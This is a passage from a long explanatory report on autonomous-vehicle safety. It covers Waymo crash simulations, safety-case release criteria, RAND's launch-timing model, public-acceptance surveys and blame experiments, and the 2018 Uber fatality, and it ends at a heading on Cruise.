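In the three unchanged collisions, another vehicle ran into the Waymo from behind. In the four milder ones, someone turned left across the Waymo's path. The estimated chance of a serious injury fell from 11% to 0.7% in one of these, but only from 48% to 37% in another. In that collision, the Waymo was still travelling at 35 mph when it collided with a motorcycle.

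In the initiator's role, the simulated Waymo avoided all 52 crashes without any hard braking or swerving, mostly by obeying traffic rules and staying in its lane. The human drivers had started these crashes by running red lights, drifting out of their lanes or turning without a big enough gap. The result shows how many deaths come from ordinary bad driving, but it is little evidence of how well the software handles an emergency.

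The 82% for responders is more informative, though it comes from only 39 cases. If we treat them as a sample of such crashes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 91%. Of the 32 collisions the simulated Waymo avoided, it avoided 20 without an emergency manoeuvre, for example by slowing down early. Some of the human drivers may not have been paying attention. However, the reconstructions leave out most of the surrounding traffic, so other vehicles may have blocked a driver's view of a danger that the simulated Waymo could detect. Scanlon and colleagues also found that some of the intersection crashes were avoided only narrowly, so a small error in a reconstructed speed or position could change the result.

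### What the replayed crashes leave out

All 72 crashes are situations that at least one human driver got wrong. Software might handle every one of them and still fail in situations that people handle easily.

In the earlier worked example, the average driver meets 100,000 dangerous conflicts in 100 million miles and mishandles 1,100 of them. Suppose a self-driving car handles all 1,100 correctly but mishandles 2% of the other 98,900. It would fail 1,978 times, 80% more often than the average driver, yet it would get a perfect score on any test made up only of human crashes.

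The simulations also could not reveal most of the faults that only machines have. The simulated sensors performed at their average level and never broke down, and the road was dry in every crash for which its surface was recorded. Scanlon and colleagues accept that an automated driving system may start crashes in ways people don't, and that human drivers may behave differently around it. Waymo looks for such problems by analysing hazards, testing on roads and simulating ordinary driving.

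Waymo's engineers also use a larger set of simulated emergencies, numbering in the thousands, drawn from human crashes and near-crashes and from the company's own test drives. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes this set and criticises simulators that assume perfect sensing or apply one overall correction for sensor errors. For example, if a car brakes late because it took a second to recognise a cyclist, a simulator that gives the software the cyclist's position will not reproduce the delay.

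Human behavior is also hard to simulate realistically. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) presents CrashSim, a program that generates crashes in which the simulated drivers form an intention, notice the danger and then react, usually by braking. CrashSim reproduces the timing and braking seen in real crashes more closely than competing simulators do. This could correct the Chandler study's unrealistic assumption that the other driver never reacts. But CrashSim also learns from past crashes, so it is better at generating familiar emergencies than entirely new ones.

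### Comparison with an attentive driver

Doing better than the drivers in the Chandler crashes is a low standard, because police reported that many of them were impaired. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) compares Waymo's software with a simulated driver called NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), who is sober and always looking at the danger. Nobody drives like this all the time, because everyone's attention lapses.

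The model's reaction time depends on the situation. The simulated driver starts by expecting ordinary behavior, such as an oncoming car waiting before it turns left, and abandons that expectation as evidence builds that the car is turning. When the evidence builds slowly, the driver reacts later. Waymo set the timing using recordings of real crashes and near-crashes in which drivers were looking at the road. Once the driver reacts, the braking reaches 0.85 *g*, close to the limit on a dry road, in about 0.3 seconds. The driver can also swerve to either side.

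Until a conflict begins, the model copies Waymo's driving exactly, including its speed, so the comparison covers only the last moments before a possible crash. Of the 39 responder cases, Scanlon and colleagues left out the three rear-end collisions and the 20 cases in which Waymo never needed an emergency manoeuvre. In the remaining 16, Waymo avoided 12 collisions and the model avoided 10. Waymo reduced the total risk of serious injury by 93%, and the model reduced it by 84%.

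Waymo did better mainly because it reacted sooner. In three of the model's six collisions, the simulated driver had not begun to brake or swerve before the impact. If a car travelling at 45 mph brakes just in time to stop short of an obstacle, reacting half a second later would mean hitting it at about 29 mph.

The difference of two collisions is weak evidence, however. If Waymo and the model were equally good, Waymo would still have a one in four chance of avoiding the collision in both cases where only one of them crashed. Waymo's lower injury risk in all six cases where the model crashed is stronger evidence, because that would happen by luck only one time in 64.

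The modelled attentive driver nearly matched Waymo's software. Including the 20 crashes that Waymo avoided by driving cautiously, which the model would also have avoided by driving the same way, Waymo avoided 32 of the 36 crashes and the model avoided 30. Most of the benefit thus came from sobriety, attention and caution rather than superhuman reactions.

The model copies Waymo's driving before a conflict, so we can't tell from it whether an attentive person would drive as cautiously. In one case, the model did worse than the human driver in the original crash because it copied Waymo, which drove at the speed limit, while the human had been driving just below it.

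### Deciding whether to release new software

Waymo also uses the attentive-driver model when deciding whether new software is ready. It documents its reasoning in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

A safety case starts with a broad claim, for instance that the cars can carry passengers in Austin without unreasonable risk. Engineers divide it into narrower claims until they can test each one. One might be that the car gives way to pedestrians at night, supported by 1,000 simulated crossings. They also have to show that the simulator treats darkness realistically and that they haven't overlooked an important hazard. Waymo (2023) says a safety case should justify the choice of criteria and methods as well as report the results.

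Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023), in *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, set out the theory behind Waymo's safety case. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, then published the twelve criteria that Waymo uses in its reviews:

| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from faults, design gaps and foreseeable misuse |
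| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could break in, and what harm could follow |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the tests for each engineering requirement |
| Collision avoidance testing | Simulated emergencies that other road users start, scored against a reference driver such as NIEON |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles at each severity, compared with a human benchmark |
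| Impeded progress | Improper stops, strandings and slowing, including near fast roads |
| Rules of the road | How reliably the car obeys traffic law |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High-severity assessment | Situations likely to cause serious injuries, and how often new ones turn up |
| Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, judged by the worst harm they could plausibly cause |
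| Risk management | Whether staff have reviewed every risk above "very low", and on time |
| Field safety | Monitoring of cars on the road, with the power to suspend the service |

Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) says the company applies this analysis before it makes safety-relevant software updates, moves into new areas or launches new vehicles. Waymo uses the criterion on predicted collision risk to test for a positive risk balance, and most of the other criteria to look for unreasonable risk. The criterion on impeded progress also covers harm that crash comparisons leave out, such as a collision between two other vehicles caused by a Waymo stopping in a freeway lane.

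Hazards that nobody has thought of are the hardest to assess. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) requires a safety argument to cover these as well as known scenarios. Waymo's high-severity assessment addresses them partly by tracking how often engineers discover new dangerous situations. Statisticians can use such a record to estimate the chance that the next event will be of a new type, by dividing the number of types seen exactly once by the total number of events. If engineers have recorded 10,000 dangerous events, and 20 types occurred only once, the chance that the next event will be of a new type is about 0.2%. This method works only if future driving resembles past driving, so it is least reliable when a fleet enters a new city.

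At Waymo, the specialist in charge of each method writes a report on the new software, a committee of senior leaders weighs the reports and makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides whether to release it. No criterion automatically outweighs the others, although a single event has blocked a release before. The board can also approve software with conditions. It can introduce the new version to the fleet gradually, limit the total mileage, or allow fewer miles in cities where the company is less sure of the car's performance.

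An outsider can check whether the criteria make sense, but not whether a given version met them. Favarò and colleagues left out the numerical targets because they think industry and regulators should first agree on what to measure. The high-severity criterion, for example, has an X where the percentage would be. Because the targets are missing, a company could adopt all twelve criteria and still set its own targets too low. The independent reviewers of the safety case are also Waymo employees.

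*Showcasing Automated Vehicle Prototypes* (2024) noted that Waymo did not publish its release documents or disclose what it required before removing safety drivers. The 2025 paper discloses the criteria but not the results of any review. Waymo has publicly filed a statement and map of the operating conditions that California approved in November 2025. Anyone can request the police files on the Chandler crashes, but only Waymo can run its software in simulations of those crashes.

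Outsiders can compare Waymo's crash rates after a release with those of human drivers, but not with the rates Waymo predicted. If the company published its predicted crash rate for each severity before every major release, outsiders could see within months how accurate its predictions were for minor crashes, though predictions for deaths would take much longer to check. A series of accurate predictions would be a good reason to trust later ones.

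### The Enemy of Good

Policymakers also have to decide how good the cars should be before people can buy them. In *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND report, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared allowing sales once self-driving cars were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. They calculated deaths under 500 sets of assumptions about the future. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of them:

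| | Early launch | Late launch |
|---|---|---|
| On sale from | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch | 10% better than human drivers | Nearly perfect |
| About 90% better than human drivers | By 2035 | From launch |
| Automated share of miles reaches 80% | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The early launch of autonomous vehicles saved more lives over the long term in every scenario, and over the short term in most of them. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* reports that the researchers estimated the benefit at thousands of lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30.

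An early launch has two advantages in these calculations. More people use the cars in the years when a late-launch policy would still keep them off the market, and the cars improve faster because they drive more. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) lists inputs that include how quickly people adopt the cars, how much they travel, how safety changes and whether owners can upgrade cars they already own. The results depend on these assumptions, and the model's 500 runs test only the combinations that Kalra and Groves chose. RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse had co-founded the self-driving company Nuro, and said that neither the spouse nor the companies involved influenced the report.

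### Slower learning, backlash and extra driving

A much simpler model than RAND's is enough to test the conclusion:

lives saved per year = yearly deaths without the cars × automated share of miles × how much safer the cars are

Suppose human drivers would otherwise kill 36,640 people a year for 50 years, the same number as in 2025. If self-driving cars launch early, their share of miles rises steadily to 80% over 40 years, and they improve steadily from 10% to 90% safer than human drivers over the first 15 years. If they launch late, they arrive after 20 years, already 90% safer, and take another 30 years to reach 80% of miles.

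The early launch then saves 769,000 lives and the late one 396,000. Both totals are lower than RAND's, partly because RAND assumed that travel would grow, but the ratio between them is almost the same as in RAND's results. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Lives saved over 50 years | Early launch | Late launch |
|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 769,000 | 396,000 |
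| Early cars start out 10% more dangerous than people | 764,000 | 396,000 |
| Early cars take 40 years to become 90% safer | 635,000 | 396,000 |
| Early cars stop improving at 45% safer | 394,000 | 396,000 |
| Ban after 5 years, then a relaunch after 25 | 277,000 | 396,000 |
| Cars add 20% to the miles they replace | 747,000 | 387,000 |
| Cars add 92% to the miles they replace | 668,000 | 355,000 |

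Safety at launch matters little because few of the cars are on the road in the first years. This is fortunate, since showing a 10% lower death rate with 80% power would take about 50 billion miles, according to the formula from RAND's earlier study. But if the cars start out more dangerous than human drivers and don't improve, launching early causes additional deaths every year.

Slower learning reduces the benefit of an early launch but doesn't eliminate it, even if the cars take 40 years to become 90% safer. Waiting is better only if the early cars stop improving before they are about 45% safer, while engineers can still develop a car that is 90% safer without putting it on sale. Even then, owners of the early cars might be able to switch to the better technology when it becomes available.

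**A backlash** can reverse the result. In the table, early deaths lead to a ban after five years, and the cars return 20 years later, when they are 90% safer than human drivers. An early launch would still save more lives on average unless the chance of such a ban exceeded about 76%, or about 49% if the ban were permanent. These figures assume that a late launch carries no risk of a ban, although nearly perfect cars would also kill people. Kalra thought the best policy probably lay between the two extremes, because a crash involving even a fairly safe car could halt the industry.

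**Extra driving** matters most when the cars are only slightly safer than people. Total deaths are the death rate multiplied by the miles driven, so cars that are a fraction *s* safer stop saving lives once they increase driving by

*s* / (1 − *s*)

If self-driving cars were 10% safer than human drivers, an 11% increase in driving would cancel the safety benefit. If they were 50% safer, miles driven would have to double to cancel it, and if they were 90% safer, miles would have to rise tenfold. People may travel more when they can work or sleep on the way, and those who can't drive would be able to make trips they couldn't make before. These extra trips are valuable, but they also put more vehicles on the road.

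The 92% increase in miles driven in the last row is based on Waymo's share of empty miles in California and assumes that every ride replaces a trip in a private car. With that much extra driving, cars have to be 48% safer to keep total deaths the same. If they launched early, they would take about seven years to become that safe and would cause roughly 4,500 additional deaths in the meantime. That death toll is probably too high, because empty cars have no occupants who could be killed. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes is well above 48%, so its cars would be safe enough to avoid increasing total deaths if fatal crashes fell by as much.

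Since 2020, companies have started with small taxi fleets instead of selling cars to millions of people, a path that none of these rows describes. Waymo's driverless mileage in Phoenix rose from 74,000 miles in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024, according to IIHS. The fleet had a far lower rate of injury crashes than human drivers after covering less than 0.01% of the distance Americans drive in a year. Engineers can therefore learn a great deal from a limited service without exposing many people to an immature system, which weakens one of RAND's arguments for selling cars that are only 10% safer.

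A small fleet also saves few lives. If Waymo has 20,000 cars by the end of 2027 and each drives as much as its cars do now, they will cover about a billion miles a year. At the national rate, human drivers would kill about 11 people over that distance, so a fleet 80% safer would save about nine lives a year. RAND's forecast of hundreds of thousands of lives saved depends on automated cars taking over most American driving.

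## Surveys and experiments: how safe people want self-driving cars to be

Forecasts that self-driving cars will save hundreds of thousands of lives assume that most people will agree to use them. In surveys, people ask for cars much safer than the average human driver, and in most experiments they blame a machine more than a person for the same crash. But the safety level they ask for depends heavily on how researchers pose the question, and it has poorly predicted how people feel about the robotaxis already on the road.

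### Where "four to five times as safe" comes from

The best-known figure comes from Liu, Yang and Xu, who surveyed 499 people for *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019) and concluded that self-driving cars should be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones, which means 75% to 80% fewer deaths. The respondents were a convenience sample from the Chinese city of Tianjin, according to *Self-driving cars must reduce traffic fatalities by at least 75 percent* (2018), a press release about the study. The researchers calculated the multiple by comparing two groups and never asked respondents how many times as safe the cars should be.

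One randomly chosen group read about human-driven cars and the other about self-driving cars. Both then judged a series of death risks, ranging from one death a year per 1,000 people to one per 10 million. For each risk they chose "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" or "fully accept", and the researchers counted the last two as acceptance. They fitted a curve to each group's answers. Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, give the results for China:

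human-driven: share accepting = −0.079 × ln(risk) − 0.535

self-driving: share accepting = −0.072 × ln(risk) − 0.539

By these formulas, half the respondents would accept about one death a year per 480,000 people from human-driven cars, but only one per 2 million from self-driving cars. The second risk is a little over four times lower. The multiple changes with the share of the public that has to accept the risk, as it also did when the researchers repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea:

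| Share who must accept the risk | Multiple in China | Multiple in South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| 50% | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| 80% | 6.4 | 8.7 |

The multiples are large because acceptance changed little with risk. Cutting the risk tenfold raised acceptance of self-driving cars in China by only about 17 percentage points. About 40% of respondents accepted self-driving cars at the level of risk where half accepted human drivers, and closing that ten-point gap takes a fourfold cut in risk. If the gap had been five points, the multiple would have been about two. The figures for 80% acceptance are especially uncertain because they come from extending the curves below the lowest risk that respondents judged. For self-driving cars in China, the formula gives one death per 130 million people.

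The respondents' answers about human driving are hard to take literally. Half of those in China would accept it only if it were about 90 times safer than it was, yet roughly seven in ten of the people surveyed had a driving licence. Half of those in South Korea would accept it only if it were about eight times safer. People evidently live with risks they call unacceptable in a survey because they need to get around. The ratio between the two groups is more believable than either group's answers, since both probably understated the risk they would put up with.

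Peng Liu, who led both studies, called the first result "not conclusive" in an interview, *Self-Driving Cars Can’t Eliminate All Accidents So How Safe is Safe Enough?*, because it came from a single survey. The South Korean result strengthens it, but neither sample represents its country, because interviewers in both countries approached people in places such as parks, bus stations and shopping malls. The multiple was smaller for injuries, at 4.0 in South Korea and 2.4 in China.

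Liu, Wang and Vincent then tested the result more directly. They asked 273 South Korean students to imagine a taxi as safe as the average human driver, and told half of them that it drove itself. On a ten-point scale, willingness to ride averaged 6.1 for the human-driven taxi and 4.6 for the self-driving one. Another 120 South Koreans read about a self-driving taxi five times as safe. Their willingness averaged 5.6, a difference from the human-driven taxi that could be due to chance, but they reported more fear than people did about the human-driven taxi (5.4 compared with 3.5).

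The researchers took this as support for their safety multiple. But they tested no other level of safety, and with groups this small, a taxi three times as safe might have done just as well.

### Drivers who think they are better than average

People who believe they drive unusually well have a reason to want self-driving cars to be safer than the average driver. Suppose a woman thinks her risk is a fifth of the average. At the 2025 American rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, that would be 0.22. A self-driving car would have to be five times as safe as the average driver, with 80% fewer deaths, to be as safe as she thinks she is. If she also wanted a machine to be four times as safe as an equally good human driver, it would have to be 20 times as safe as the average driver, with 95% fewer deaths.

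A car twice as safe as the average driver would have a rate of 0.55, so she would expect it to make her trips two and a half times as dangerous. If she is actually an average driver, the car would halve her risk. She may also be overestimating how much good driving can reduce her risk, because other people can still hit her. If other people's mistakes accounted for 30% of an average driver's risk, even a perfect driver would face that 30%, which is more than the fifth she assumes for herself.

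Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, tested whether such beliefs explain people's demands. Their first survey used a nationally representative American sample, with 1,745 usable answers. They asked half the respondents how safe a self-driving Uber or Lyft would have to be, "compared to the average human", before they would ride in it. The other half answered the same question about a human Uber or Lyft driver. The scale ran from 0% (an average accident rate) to 100% (no accidents).

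Only 11% of respondents would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver, the level at which RAND's early-launch policy would allow sales. Respondents also estimated what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. The median answer was 66%, which implies that the median respondent saw their own risk as about a third of the average. A car would need to be about three times as safe as the average driver to match that.

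That answer is more plausible than it looks, because the average includes the worst drivers. If a tenth of drivers caused 70% of all accidents, the other nine tenths would have a third of the average accident rate, and about two thirds of accidents would disappear if everyone drove like them. The second survey, of 896 people, avoided this problem by asking respondents to rank themselves against other drivers. The median respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of American drivers. Many of these claims must be wrong, since at least half the respondents placed themselves in the safest 24%.

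In both surveys, people who thought they were safer drivers demanded safer cars. In the first, those who rated themselves more than 75% safer than average had less than a quarter of the odds of accepting a car that was 75% safer. The link was weaker in the second survey. Some of the link may come from people who tend to choose high numbers on any scale, because respondents answered both questions in much the same way.

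The third study was an experiment with 1,925 online workers. Half of them first read a short text saying that most people overrate themselves, with driving as one of the examples. This lowered the average rank they gave themselves from the 73rd percentile to the 61st. It also lowered the standard they set for a human driver, but had no detectable effect on the standard they set for a self-driving car. So although people's high opinion of their own driving goes along with high demands on machines, it may not cause them.

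Participants wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers, on average, and a human driver to be safer than 68%. Most of this demand for safety therefore applied to human drivers too. Yet people take taxis every day without knowing the driver's crash record. A few participants were more lenient toward machines than toward people. In the second survey, 19 would have ridden in a self-driving car that was among the worst drivers in the country, while only one would have accepted a human driver that bad.

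These percentiles can't be converted into a multiple like Liu's, because Shariff and colleagues didn't ask how much safer one driver is than another. The second survey also mixed two scales. Its examples described cars "10% safer" and "50% safer" than the average human, but respondents had to say what percentage of drivers the car should be safer than. A respondent who answered 50 could have wanted either half as many deaths or a car safer than half of all drivers.

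### Blame when a person and a machine share the driving

Demands for safety may also reflect how people expect to feel after a crash. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked Americans about imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. In the main scenarios, one driver controlled the car and a second monitored it. Each could be a person or a machine.

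When the first driver was on a safe course and the second wrongly steered into the pedestrian, people mostly blamed the second driver. Whether that driver was human made no reliable difference. When the first driver made a mistake and the second failed to correct it, they blamed the human more than the machine in all five studies:

| Study | Participants | Extra blame on the human, in points out of 100 |
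|---|---|---|
| Short descriptions of a crash | 786 | 16.9 |
| Repeat with other types of car for comparison | 382 | 17.5 |
| Choice between hitting one pedestrian or five | 389 | 3.6 |
| Mock newspaper articles | 375 | 10.7 |
| Mock newspaper articles, nationally representative sample | 2,000 | 2.6 |

The gap was in the same direction in every study, but its size varied. In the last study, which best represents the American public, it was statistically significant but too small to matter much.

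The results apply to driver assistance, not to robotaxis. People gave a machine 75.6 points of blame for failing to swerve when it was the only driver, but 59.5 when a human was supervising it. A carmaker that keeps a person at the wheel may therefore be blamed less than a robotaxi company would be for the same error.

Peng Liu and Yuan Du also studied cars that a human and a machine drive together, but their participants blamed the machine more. *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver When Accidents Happen*, a summary by the Society for Risk Analysis, describes an experiment in which 325 Chinese participants read about a death caused by only one of the two. They gave the machine and its manufacturer 7.92 points of blame out of 10, and gave the human driver 7.42 for an equivalent crash. Both this result and that of Awad and colleagues can be true, because Awad and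 colleagues asked people to divide the blame for a crash in which both drivers had failed, while Liu and Du compared crashes in which only one had. The half-point difference may also be partly due to wording, because the news report described the machine's failure as a "malfunction" and the human's as "inattentiveness".

### Harsher judgments of the same crash

When there is no human to share the blame, people usually judge a self-driving car more harshly than a human driver who does the same thing. *How Humans Judge Machines*, a 2021 book by César Hidalgo and colleagues, describes experiments with 5,903 Americans, including scenarios in which a falling tree or a dog running into the road caused an accident. Participants considered the self-driving car's actions more harmful than the human driver's, even though neither had made a mistake. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern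 with a new crash scenario in *Road Rage Against the Machine*, a study whose plan they registered in advance.

Legal training doesn't seem to remove the difference. In *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022) gave 967 American trial judges descriptions of accidents that differed only in whether a human was driving. The judges assigned more responsibility to the self-driving car, and those who set compensation awarded more for the same injury.

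However, people judge human drivers more harshly than machines in some crashes. Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues (2023), in *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, showed 206 people in Britain six traffic incidents and told half of them that a computer was driving. People blamed the computer more in five of the incidents, but blamed the human driver more in the sixth, where pedestrians stepped out from in front of a stopped bus. The researchers suspected that participants expected a person to foresee that passengers leaving a bus might cross the road, but didn't expect this of a machine.

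They tested this idea with another 200 people by changing how predictable the danger was. When a pedestrian stepped out without warning, people blamed the machine more, presumably because they thought a computer should react quickly. When there were clear warning signs, they blamed the human more. The effect was small and only just statistically significant, but it fits the first experiment. If it holds up, the public will be least forgiving when robotaxis fail in sudden emergencies.

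The severity of the outcome affects how much more people blame machines than humans in some studies but not in others. Zhang and colleagues found that people blamed machines more than humans after a collision but not after a near miss. In *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?*, 396 participants judged crashes between vehicles and pedestrians, and a worse outcome did not change how blame differed between types of vehicle. They placed little blame on the person using a fully self-driving car and much on its manufacturer and the government. Zhang and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which making a situation harder reduced blame for humans and machines by the same amount.

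The judgments may be harsher partly because people feel betrayed when something meant to protect them hurts them. Shariff and colleagues describe an experiment by Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff in which participants chose between two vaccines. One had a 2% chance of not working, and the other had a 1% chance of not working plus a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself. Participants chose the first, although its total risk was about twice as high. A self-driving car that prevents many deaths but causes a few resembles the second vaccine. These experiments don't show whether people are right to treat the two kinds of harm differently, which is a moral question.

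### Losing trust in a machine after a mistake

Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey introduced the term "algorithm aversion" in 2015 for people's tendency to abandon a computer program after seeing it make mistakes. Their participants chose between a program's forecasts and a person's, for example of how well students would do. Those who had watched the program make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it forecast better than the person. But in other experiments, people who hadn't seen a program make mistakes followed its advice more readily than a person's.

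Shariff and colleagues use the term more loosely. Their respondents hadn't watched a self-driving car fail, so the answers show that people prefer a human driver to an equally safe machine, but not that they lose trust in a machine faster.

The experiments by Zhang and colleagues come closer to testing this for cars. After reading about a collision, participants trusted the computer less than the human driver, and the difference was smaller after a near miss. Their trust in the computer also correlated strongly (about 0.6) with how much they had trusted self-driving cars in general before the experiment. The corresponding correlations for human drivers were 0.3 or less. People seem to judge a human driver as an individual but a self-driving car as an example of its kind. This is partly reasonable, since thousands of robotaxis can run the same software, but one company's crash could also reduce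 trust in another company's cars.

In a second paper, Dietvorst and his colleagues found that people were more willing to use an imperfect program if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Passengers in a robotaxi can't correct its steering, but three quarters of the Americans surveyed by Batur and Pendyala in *America meets the self-driving car* wanted to be able to take manual control if something went wrong. People who had already ridden in a self-driving car were just as likely to want this.

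### The 2026 polls

Two large American surveys from early 2026 found very similar feelings about riding in self-driving cars, although their headline numbers look different. William Bishop (2026), in *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*, reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February. Batur and Pendyala surveyed 8,567 adults in February and March.

| | Pew | Batur and Pendyala |
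|---|---|---|
| Question | How comfortable they would be riding in a "driverless car" | "How comfortable would you feel" riding alone in an "autonomous vehicle" |
| At least somewhat comfortable | 23% | 24.7% |
| Have ridden in one | 5% | 7% |
| Comfortable, among riders | 40% (extremely or very) | 72% (somewhat or very) |
| Comfortable, among non-riders | 5% (extremely or very) | 21% (somewhat or very) |

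In Pew's survey, 71% of adults were "not too" or "not at all" comfortable with the idea, and 43% chose "not at all".

Older polls used different questions, so their results can't simply be added to the series. The American Automobile Association asks whether people would trust a self-driving vehicle. In its 2025 survey of 888 adults, 13% said they would, up from 9% a year earlier but below the 15% of 2022, according to Kelley Blue Book's *Survey: 13% Would Trust a Self-Driving Car*. With samples of that size, a four-point rise is about the largest that chance would be likely to produce.

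Pavlov (2026), in *Self-driving cars are clearer than ever, but Americans still won't get in*, reports on an annual survey by the research company J.D. Power. In 2026, 58% of Americans could correctly define full automation, up from 43% two years earlier, but their confidence in self-driving cars had not changed. In another poll, reported by TechYes, 32% of respondents said they would prefer a human driver even if robotaxis were safe and cheaper.

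### Riders and non-riders

In both 2026 surveys, people who had ridden in a self-driving car were far more comfortable with the technology than those who had not. Riding may well reassure people, but people who are already comfortable are also more likely to try it.

People who were already comfortable with robotaxis may have been more likely to ride in them, which could explain Pew's figures even if no ride changed anyone's mind. Riders who were extremely or very comfortable made up 2% of all adults, while about 7% of all adults felt that way. If rides changed no one's feelings, about 30% of people who were already comfortable took one, compared with about 3% of everyone else. Enthusiasts could plausibly be nine times as likely to try a robotaxi. Riders also tend to be younger, richer and better educated, and to live in the West, where most robotaxi service is. To test whether rides change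 people's minds, researchers could offer free rides to a random half of a group of volunteers and survey everyone before and afterwards.

Some of the people who said they had ridden in a self-driving car may not have done so. Five percent of American adults is about 13 million people. By the time of Pew's survey, Waymo's cars had driven a little under 200 million miles without a human driver. If half of those miles were with passengers and the average ride was five miles, the cars had given about 20 million rides. That is only one and a half rides for each person who claimed one, or three if people usually rode in pairs, which seems too few since many customers ride regularly. Some respondents may have been thinking of a Tesla or another car with driver assistance, in which case the surveys don't compare true robotaxi riders with everyone else.

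### What people say and what they do

Waymo's half a million paid rides a week show that many people will trust a machine with their safety, which is consistent with the polls. The 7% of adults who are extremely or very comfortable number about 19 million, so if they took all of those rides, each would ride about once every nine months. Many of them live where no robotaxis operate, but the business could still grow a great deal without winning over any sceptics. Ridership so far shows only what the most willing people do, at current prices and in a few cities.

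How much safer people say self-driving cars must be doesn't predict very well how comfortable they are with them. Human drivers would have had 5.6 times as many injury crashes as Waymo's cars over the same distance, which is more than either the Chinese or the South Korean respondents required for injuries. If meeting that requirement were enough, most people should be comfortable by now. Many of them may not know or believe Waymo's record, or they may dislike the idea for other reasons, such as having no control. Waymo had paying passengers years before it could show how safe its cars were. Riders seem to judge by whether earlier trips went well, the price and the wait, rather than by the crash rate.

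When researchers randomly assign people to read about a human or a machine in otherwise identical hypothetical scenarios, a difference in the answers is good evidence that people treat the two differently. The answers are much weaker evidence of how many people would ride in a car with a given crash rate, because the respondents have no trip to make, no fare to pay and no alternative to compare it with.

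Survey answers about whom to blame for a crash may carry over to real life better than answers about whether people would ride in a self-driving car. Awad and colleagues point out that the large gaps studies have found between imagined and real situations mostly concern what people would do themselves, not how they judge others. Even so, people might judge a real crash differently after seeing a video of it or hearing from the victim's family than they judge an imaginary one described in three sentences.

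Ridership also doesn't measure the views of people who share the street with robotaxis but never use one. In Batur and Pendyala's survey, only 22% of respondents would feel comfortable walking or cycling near a self-driving car, and three quarters thought communities should have a say in how AI is used in transport. Non-riders can't avoid the risk by taking a different taxi, but they can complain to the city or vote for candidates who promise to ban the cars, and a serious crash gives them a reason to do so.

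## Case reports: what followed serious crashes and failures

Regulators' reactions to self-driving failures have depended only loosely on how serious the injuries were. Cruise lost its California permits over a crash the victim survived, and Waymo had to leave the state's freeways after incidents with no known injuries. Regulators responded most harshly to driverless services when a company hid part of what its car had done, or when a failure kept happening after the company had announced a fix.

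### The Uber test car, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to the ride-hailing company Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's experimental software was driving the car, a Volvo. Unlike today's driverless robotaxis, it had an employee, Rafaela Vasquez, at the wheel to take over if the software made a mistake.

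The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, early enough for the car to stop gently. But the software switched several times between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. At each switch it discarded its record of her movement, so it failed to predict that she would walk into the car's lane. Uber's engineers had not designed the software to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

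The software detected the coming collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before responding, because false alarms had been making its cars brake hard. After that second, the car could no longer avoid the pedestrian. It sounded an alarm, slowed slightly and hit her at 39 mph. If it had braked at once, as hard as the attentive driver in Waymo's model does, it would have hit her at about 13 mph, a speed that most pedestrians survive. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own automatic emergency brake during automated driving. That brake prevented the collision in 17 of 20 simulated variations on the crash.

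Vasquez was looking at a phone and braked only after the impact. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one a few months earlier. The NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor safety management, Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk as contributing factors.

Uber stopped all testing within a day or so of the crash. Arizona's governor, who had welcomed the company to the state, suspended its testing there eight days after the crash. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family the same month, closed its Arizona test operation in May, and resumed testing on a small scale in Pittsburgh in December. In 2020 it sold its self-driving unit to a competitor, Aurora. The rest of the industry carried on, and Waymo began charging passengers around Phoenix before the end of 2018.

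The American Automobile Association found that the share of American drivers afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% in spring 2018. A Tesla driver using driver assistance also died in California five days after Herzberg's death, so the survey can't separate the effects of the two crashes.

### The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian, 2023

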